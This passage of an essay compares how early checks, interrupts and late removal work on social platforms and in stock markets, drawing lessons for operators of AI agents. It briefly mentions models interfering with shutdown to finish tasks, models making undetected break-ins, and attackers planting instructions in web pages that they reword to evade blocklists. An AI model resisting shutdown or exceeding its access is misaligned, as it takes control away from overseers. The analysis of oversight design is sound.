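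Defenders of early checks can reply that some of these checks restrain people much less than others. A reconsideration prompt leaves the decision with the author. Hash matching blocks only material that someone has already judged, although it can also block lawful uses of the same footage. Facebook, for example, prohibited the Christchurch video even in clips in news reports. Truong and colleagues recommend making doubtful posts less visible while someone reviews them properly. Ofcom proposed something similar in 2025. DIGIT reported that, under the proposal, platforms would not recommend a post that showed signs of being illegal until they had reviewed it. The author can still publish the post and followers can still find it, but it doesn't reach millions of strangers during the review.

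The reply is convincing for known images of child abuse and for prompts that a user can dismiss, but much weaker for a general filter that silently blocks new posts.

This objection doesn't apply to most gates on agents, because actions such as deleting a database record are not speech. It does apply when an agent publishes something on a user's behalf. A shop that puts a gate on its own agent restrains only itself and can remove the gate. But if the company that supplies the agent imposes the gate, a user whose article is blocked has much the same complaint as an author blocked by a platform, and should at least be given a reason and a way to appeal.

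### Two live broadcasts

On content platforms, live video is the closest equivalent to an agent partway through a run. The times below for the Christchurch attack come from the Royal Commission of Inquiry, except the last, which follows from Facebook's account.

| Time on 15 March 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.28 pm | The attacker posts a link to his Facebook page on 8chan, a message board |
| 1.33 pm | He begins to stream from a camera on his helmet |
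| 1.40 pm | He fires the first shots |
| 1.41 pm | Police receive the first emergency call |
| 1.51 pm | The stream stops |
| About 2.02 pm | A Facebook user reports the video for the first time |

The stream ran for 17 minutes with fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it while it was live. Facebook removed the recording within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, so at least 95% of them came after the broadcast ended. Hiding the recording until someone had checked it would have prevented far more views than cutting off the stream, but it would not have prevented the copying. An 8chan user had already linked to a copy on another site before Facebook knew about the video.

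Automatic detection and triage both failed. Facebook's detector did not react because, Rosen explains, it had too few examples of such footage to learn from. A more sensitive detector might also have flagged thousands of streamed video games, making the real attack harder to find. In triage, Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but to reports about recently ended videos only if they concerned suicide. The first report gave another reason, so it went through a slower procedure.

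Some people proposed a broadcast delay like the one television stations use. Rosen objected that Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day and that a delay would also slow reports from viewers. He was right about the reports as long as Facebook relied on viewers to detect the problem. A delay, like a buffer for a model's text, is useful only if something checks the material during it, and Facebook's software had not recognised this video.

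On 14 May 2022, a gunman who had studied the Christchurch attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed it on Twitch. This time, stopping the stream partway through worked about as well as anyone could hope. The broadcast lasted about 25 minutes, most of which showed him driving, and Twitch cut it off within two minutes of the first shots. Ofcom puts the total audience at 28 or fewer.

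Millions of people saw the footage anyway, because someone, probably a viewer, had recorded it. According to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), one copy on Streamable, a small video site, got more than 3 million views. A Facebook post linking to that copy was shared 46,000 times and stayed up for more than ten hours. When journalists alerted Streamable early on the Sunday, they got an automatic reply that its staff worked Monday to Friday.

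The large platforms shared hashes through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The forum declared an emergency about two hours after the attack, and over the next day its members added about 870 images and videos to its database. Hash matching would probably have caught the video itself on Facebook, but people posted links to Streamable, which was not a member and which Facebook didn't control.

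Reducing the audience lowers the chance that anyone makes a copy, but less than proportionally. If each viewer independently had a 5% chance of saving and sharing the video, the chance of at least one copy would be almost 100% with 200 viewers and still 76% with 28. The real chance per viewer may have been higher, because the gunman had sent the link to people he chose.

The audience's motives also seem to matter. Ofcom compared the Buffalo shooting with one in Memphis four months later, which the gunman streamed on Facebook. The industry forum declared the same kind of emergency both times, but the Memphis footage spread much less. Ofcom attributes the difference largely to a small, dedicated group that promoted the Buffalo video. Two cases can't establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that the platforms' response worked whenever a video fails to spread.

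Platforms can also limit who may livestream. YouTube requires at least 50 subscribers before someone can stream from a phone, and after the Christchurch attack Facebook barred users from streaming if they had broken certain rules. Like restrictions on an agent's tools, these limits don't depend on recognising harm as it happens.

### How much a late removal achieves

The value of removing a post depends on how much of its spread is still to come. Schneider and Rizoiu describe this with two quantities. The *potential harm*, n, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly causes. The *half-life* is the time by which half of those further posts have appeared. They cite separate estimates of the half-life of ordinary posts, which range from 24 minutes on Twitter to 3.75 months on Pinterest.

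Each further post can cause others, so one post leads to a total, including itself, of:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

In their model, responses arrive quickly at first and then tail off slowly. If the platform removes every harmful post after a delay of Δ, each one directly causes only:

n_Δ = n × [1 − (c / (c + Δ))^θ]

Here c is a short waiting time before people respond, which they set to half a minute. The exponent θ controls how quickly interest fades, and it follows from the half-life:

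half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)

The share of harm avoided is the reduction in the total:

harm avoided = 1 − (1 − n) / (1 − n_Δ)

They estimated these quantities from tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which people often use to deny climate change. The typical values were n = 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes. Then 2^(1/θ) = 7.48 / 0.5 + 1 = 15.96, which gives θ ≈ 0.25. For removal after 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes:

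n_Δ = 0.75 × [1 − (0.5 / 1,440.5)^0.25] ≈ 0.65

harm avoided = 1 − 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

The 29% matches the published figure. The other rows apply the same equations.

| Time until removal | Posts directly caused by each post | Total posts, including the first | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 7.48 minutes (one half-life) | 0.38 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% |
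| 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 1 week | 0.69 | 3.2 | 20% |

Even instant removal would avoid only 75% of the harm, because the first post counts as harm. The first hour of delay reduces the harm avoided by more than the next 23 hours combined.

Removing content after a day, or about 190 half-lives, still achieves something because responses tail off slowly. The model implies that about 14% of direct responses arrive after the first 24 hours. If interest instead halved every 7.48 minutes, practically none would be left by then. The benefit of late removal therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

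More contagious topics benefit more from late removal, because each response the platform prevents would have caused more of its own. For #americafirst, with n = 0.44, removal after 24 hours avoids only 13%, even though its half-life is longer.

The model also assumes that the platform removes every later harmful post as promptly as the first. That was untrue of the Buffalo video, because most of its audience watched it on sites where Twitch could not remove it.

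### Corrections that arrive late

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), adds a correction to a post instead of removing it. Users write notes, other users rate them, and X displays only those rated "helpful." *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that the notes significantly reduce further engagement with misleading posts, and that how quickly a note appears explains much of the variation. Among posts in the slowest quarter, whose notes took 47 hours or more to appear, average growth over the next two days was 13.6% higher for views and 27% higher for replies. A late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading.

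Most Community Notes appear late or not at all. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health claims. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the rating took another 7.2. Almost 88% of the notes never collected enough ratings for a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the feature's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one rated helpful.

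The half-life model gives a rough estimate of how much of a post's spread a note can still affect. If health claims spread like #climatescam tweets, about 85% of the direct responses to a post would arrive in the first 17.6 hours, the sum of the two medians. A note that stopped every later response would prevent the remaining 15% of responses, and one that halved them would prevent 7 or 8%. The share of views could differ, but a note can work well on the people who see it and still do little to reduce a post's total reach.

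Authors also seem to face little penalty for receiving a note. The same review cites research in which a note did not meaningfully reduce an author's follower count, so authors have little reason to be more careful next time.

### How long removal takes now

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation decision. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 statements about illegal content to estimate how long it stayed online. The table compares their estimates with the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite, where available.

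| Platform | Half-life of an ordinary post | Expected time until removal | Removal time in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | – | 6 days | – |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 31 days | 425 |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 87 days | 104 |
| Snapchat | – | 136 days | – |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 286 days | 33 |

In a simulation of a network of about 10,000 users, removing illegal content within nine hours on average almost eliminated it. When removal took one day on average, the number of people who saw any illegal content fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no appreciable difference to the amount in circulation. By this measure, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were removing illegal posts too late to limit their spread.

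The averages hide large differences between kinds of content. Copyright claims made up 92% of YouTube's statements and took 276 days, while hate speech took 12 days. TikTok removed content that endangered children after about a day. The estimates also cover only posts that a platform eventually removed and labelled illegal. Truong and colleagues left out the more than 99% of decisions in the database that platforms file as breaches of their own rules.

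Most of the delay seems to occur before anyone notices the post. Platforms report that they typically act within 24 hours of being notified, so a legal deadline that starts at notification would not shorten most of the delay. Anthropic likewise did not notice its models' break-ins until it searched its records.

More recent records are hard to use. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined the second half of 2025 and found that some platforms had stopped filing for days at a time, in Pinterest's case for 16 days. It measured how long platforms took to file a decision, not how long the post had been up. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. *Record Sufficiency*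 (2026) notes that the database gives the date of a decision but not the time, which is too coarse to distinguish a prompt removal from a useless one when a post has a half-life of 24 minutes.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger creates the same problem as the Buffalo stream. The shop can stop the run after one message, but the recipient can copy the list within seconds, and the shop can't delete those copies. For material that could do harm if copied, the platforms' experience supports a check before release. A quick interrupt is still useful because it stops other harm in the same run, but it isn't a reliable way to contain a leak.

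The comparison is weaker for harm that nobody copies, and the half-life model doesn't cover such harm. For example, a wrongly deleted record doesn't spread to other sites, and restoring it from a backup tomorrow may be nearly as good as restoring it today.

The largest difference is that an agent's operator has more control over the source of the behavior than a platform does. A platform receives posts from millions of independent people, and banning one of them doesn't change what the others do. Twitch carried more than 2 million hours of video a day in 2022, so watching all of it would have taken 250,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An agent's operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which tools it has, so a corrected instruction applies to every later run. An operator can also pause every agent while it investigates, whereas a platform that did this would silence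 all its users.

An operator's control over its agents makes gates more practical for agents than for social media. The operator can route every email through one outbox and wait a minute for a check without interfering with anyone's right to speak. A single flaw can also affect every run at once, because the copies of an agent share a model and usually the same software.

However, an operator has no more control over attackers who plant instructions in web pages than Facebook had over the people who kept editing the Christchurch video. They can reword a blocked instruction until it no longer matches anything on a blocklist. Limiting what the agent can access is a more dependable defence against them than recognising the attack, because an agent without access to the customer list can't leak it.

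## What trading controls show about timing

Programs place many of the orders on a modern stock exchange, and a faulty program can lose millions of dollars in a minute. Markets therefore have controls at all three stages. Brokers reject some orders before they reach an exchange, and exchanges halt trading when prices move too far and can cancel some trades afterwards.

### Limits, halts and cancellations

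In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to set trading limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, checking orders both individually and together over a short period. The broker has to control these limits itself, so a customer can't switch them off. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, reports that inspectors still find brokers with missing or unreasonable limits.

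Halts apply either to one stock or to the whole market. For a single stock, the exchange sets a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. The exchange won't execute a trade outside the band, so the band works as a gate. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in every US stock when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the thresholds. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

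Exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those at prices far from what the shares were worth shortly before.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of as their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

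The trader did check the total, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, classes 65 of them as hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest as soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. One of these should have warned that the whole basket was over $100 million, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the total could not be found. A last box did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", much as people with approval fatigue do when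 they supervise agents.

The table accounts for the full $444 billion, using the FCA's figures.

| What happened to the orders | Type of check | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | Gate | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | Gate | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | Interrupt | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them | Interrupt | $24.6 billion |
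| Buyers bought the shares | None | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks limited each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares, but nothing limited the basket as a whole. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket, which would have cancelled the entire order. That limit was roughly 70 times the order the trader intended, so it would seldom have blocked legitimate work, and the mistaken order was more than 100 times the limit.

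Operators of agents can copy this with little effort. A cap far above normal use will raise few false alarms and still catch the largest mistakes, provided it applies to the total. A limit of $500 per refund would not stop an agent from issuing a thousand refunds of $400. A loose cap can still miss large errors, as New York's limit would have missed one of $3 billion.

Once the orders reached the trading system, the most useful protection was probably its slow pace. The system was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, and in nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Four automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders. Like denial limits for agents, some of them reacted to the rate of orders, regardless of whether the trade made sense. Another control, which suspended a stock once its price had moved 15%, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had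 raised its threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed the setting since.

The human monitors did worse. The trading system raised 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The desk covering for that team did not act on them, even while its staff phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the problem was over.

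At 9:07, the trader noticed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet on rising prices. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The system had sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares per second. Had it continued at that pace, it would have sold roughly $3.5 billion by the time of the email.

European share prices fell just over 4% within five minutes and soon recovered. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, reviewed the trades there and found no reason to cancel them, according to ForexLive (2022). Citigroup could then take only compensating actions, such as buying shares back at the market price. It lost $48 million, or 3.4% of what it had sold. The two British regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, and Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reported a further fine of €350,000 from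 the Finnish exchange.

An earlier Citigroup error shows that a gate can also cause harm. In 2018, a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it up and got 2 million shares through, but they didn't see the rejected sale until after the closing auction ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. An edit monitor can prevent this problem with agents by releasing related actions only together.

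### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, had neither an effective limit at the last step nor an automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held an old program. Because of an earlier change, that program could no longer detect when an order was complete.

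When the market opened, the old program began filling 212 customer orders and didn't stop. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, or around 1,500 per second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about ten times Citigroup's loss. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

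Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router but did not adequately check the orders leaving it. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, so comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault almost at once. An agent's operator can make the same comparison without judging content. For example, if a task calls for forty emails, the operator can set the mail service to block the forty-first.

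Knight also had a warning before any harm occurred. From 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, managers could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order.

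Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those as well. Restoring an earlier version after a bad update is sound only if the earlier version is safe. Disconnecting the router first would have given them time to check that, but Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect it.

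A market-wide circuit breaker did not help, because it reacts to a fall in the whole index and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others. Similarly, an operator who watches only the average behaviour of many agents could miss one that is doing serious damage.

### Whether halts calm a market

The best evidence on market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when the pandemic triggered the 7% circuit breaker on four days. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, including one on 16 March that began one second after it.

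The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Quoted prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with trading firms as advisers, so its members were judging rules they had written or worked under. It also had no comparable market without a halt to check against, so prices might have settled anyway.

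*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses the second problem more directly with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an outcome between an affected group and an unaffected one. It found that stocks became more volatile and more expensive to trade immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the study concludes that the halts helped on balance.

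Halting one security at a time can cause problems when others depend on its price. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in US markets. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many stocks and trade as one. Nearly half of the stocks in such funds had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening, so traders had little basis for pricing the funds. Pausing one agent can create a similar problem. If the agent that updates a shop's inventory stops, the agent that takes orders may keep selling from old figures.

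Trading halts have been frequent in South Korea in 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the thresholds for the main share index, the KOSPI. A fall of 8% or 15% stops trading for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows. A fall of 20% closes the market. A milder measure, the "sidecar", temporarily restricts trading by programs. On 28 July, the exchange activated a sidecar early in the session, but the index kept falling and reached the 8% threshold at about 10:15.

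The exchange triggered the breaker again on 6 November, three minutes after the opening. It was the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A halt can interrupt a panic, but it doesn't remove the reason for selling, which that day was worry about the future of AI data centres. Likewise, if the same control keeps stopping an agent, its operator should look for the cause instead of just restarting the agent.

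### The magnet effect

An approaching halt may itself speed up selling, because investors want to get out before they are locked in. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Suppose a share closed at $100 yesterday and trading stops at $93. The share would be worth $95 if there were no halts, but anyone caught in one expects to get only $90 afterwards. With a 10% chance of a halt, the share is worth:

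0.9 × $95 + 0.1 × $90 = $94.50

This lower price is nearer to $93, so a halt becomes more likely and the share's value falls further. If investors come to see a 50% chance of a halt, the value drops to $92.50, below the threshold. The rule has then caused a halt that would not otherwise have been needed.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing analyse the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. As MIT Sloan explains, they compared a model market with a circuit breaker to an identical one without, and found that the breaker generally lowers prices. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares. They can't sell during a halt if the news gets worse, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. The buyers who remain are more pessimistic and pay less. Everyone can foresee this, so prices fall earlier, and a halt becomes more likely as the threshold gets closer.

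China's experience fits the model. In January 2016, it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January. On the second occasion, it fell 7% within about two minutes of reopening from the pause and closed less than half an hour after the day's trading began. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from these two days how much of the selling the rule caused.

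The first use of the American breaker, on 27 October 1997, went much the same way. Trading stopped when the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this may have added to the selling.

Evidence from March 2020 suggests that there was no strong magnet effect, in which prices are drawn toward a threshold that triggers a trading halt. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group added that the index came close to the 7% threshold on 11 March, when it fell 6.07%, and to the 13% threshold on 16 March, when it fell 12.18%, but did not reach either. Two cases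 prove little, and both groups represent exchanges, but a strong magnet effect should have shown up in trading before the halts.

The gap between thresholds may explain much of the disagreement. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt would end trading for the day. In the United States, the market would have to fall a further six points after the first halt to trigger another 15-minute pause, and a further 13 points after that first halt to close for the day. Being unable to sell for 15 minutes does little harm to most investors. No fall has yet come near 20% under the current American rules, so nobody knows whether investors would rush to sell as the market approached that threshold.

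An agent has no savings to protect, but it may still act differently when it expects to be stopped. Some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish their tasks. An operator can reduce this risk by not telling the agent how close it is to a limit, since an agent, unlike an investor, usually doesn't need to know what will halt it.

### Which trades exchanges cancel

The best-known mass cancellation of trades followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% in 13 minutes that afternoon, then recovered within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker then in force required a 10% fall, so it never triggered. But about one in seven securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 pm price, and some shares sold for a penny.

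That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 pm level. An investor who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, but one who had sold for $41 did not.

A cut-off like this can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought that share for $30 during the crash and resold it moments later for $45. The exchange cancels the purchase because it was 70% below the earlier price, but lets the resale stand because it was only 55% below. The trader now has to deliver a share they no longer own, and buying one at the restored price of $100 costs them $55 more than they received. Traders who fear this may stay out of a crash, just when the market most needs buyers. Later that year, exchanges adopted preset thresholds, from 3% for an expensive share in an isolated error to 30% when an error affects more than 20 stocks,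 so traders can at least judge the risk before they trade.

Exchanges can also cancel trades made after a halt should have begun. During the four halts of March 2020, the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that were reported after trading should have stopped. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where staff halted trading by hand about a minute late, let all of its roughly 4,400 late contracts stand.

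More recently, a fault stopped Nasdaq's Nordic trading system from sending out information about orders at eight seconds past 5 pm on 29 July 2025. Markets Media's *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades* (2025) reported that Nasdaq cancelled every later trade in shares, exchange-traded products and equity derivatives in Stockholm, Helsinki and Iceland. Nasdaq had let Citigroup's trades stand in 2022, when Nasdaq's systems were working and a customer had made the mistake. Cancelling trades protects confidence in the market's prices, but it doesn't reliably rescue whoever made the error.

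### Why most tool calls are harder to cancel

An exchange can cancel a trade because it holds a single record of what both sides agreed, and both have accepted its rules as a condition of trading. Cancelling is also easier before the money and shares have changed hands. In 2010, buyers and sellers had three business days to make that exchange, so when the exchanges cancelled trades on the evening of the flash crash, they had nothing to recover. The delay is now one business day, which still leaves time to cancel trades the same evening.

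Few tool calls have all these advantages. A stranger who receives a customer list has never agreed to give it back, and a supplier keeps its own record of an order and may refuse to cancel it. The closest parallels are actions inside one organisation, such as moving stock between a shop's two warehouses, where one manager has authority over both sides. Railway's delayed deletion also comes close.

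An operator can arrange in advance for more of an agent's actions to be reversible. For example, a shop could have its agents pay suppliers through a service that holds each payment for a day, during which the shop can cancel it. Suppliers would be paid later, and the shop would need someone to review the payments before they go out.

### Who decides during a halt

A halt doesn't correct anything by itself. During the flash crash, trading in the main stock index futures paused for only five seconds, and prices then recovered because other traders, many of them using programs, were ready with new orders. In March 2020, exchange staff and regulators opened a conference call before each 7% fall and stayed on it until every stock had reopened. At Citigroup, the suspended orders stayed suspended without anyone's help, but the other 42 kept trading because nobody acted on the alerts.

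Markets reopen automatically after a halt because keeping them closed is also harmful, for example to someone who needs to sell shares to pay a debt. A 15-minute halt also gives thousands of investors time to reconsider, and each can decide separately whether to trade. When an agent stops, only one person may be able to judge whether it should continue, and that person may be asleep. If a timer restarts the run before they look at it, the halt only postpones the harm. An agent should normally stay stopped until someone decides whether it should continue, and a task that can't be left half finished overnight should run only when that person is on duty.
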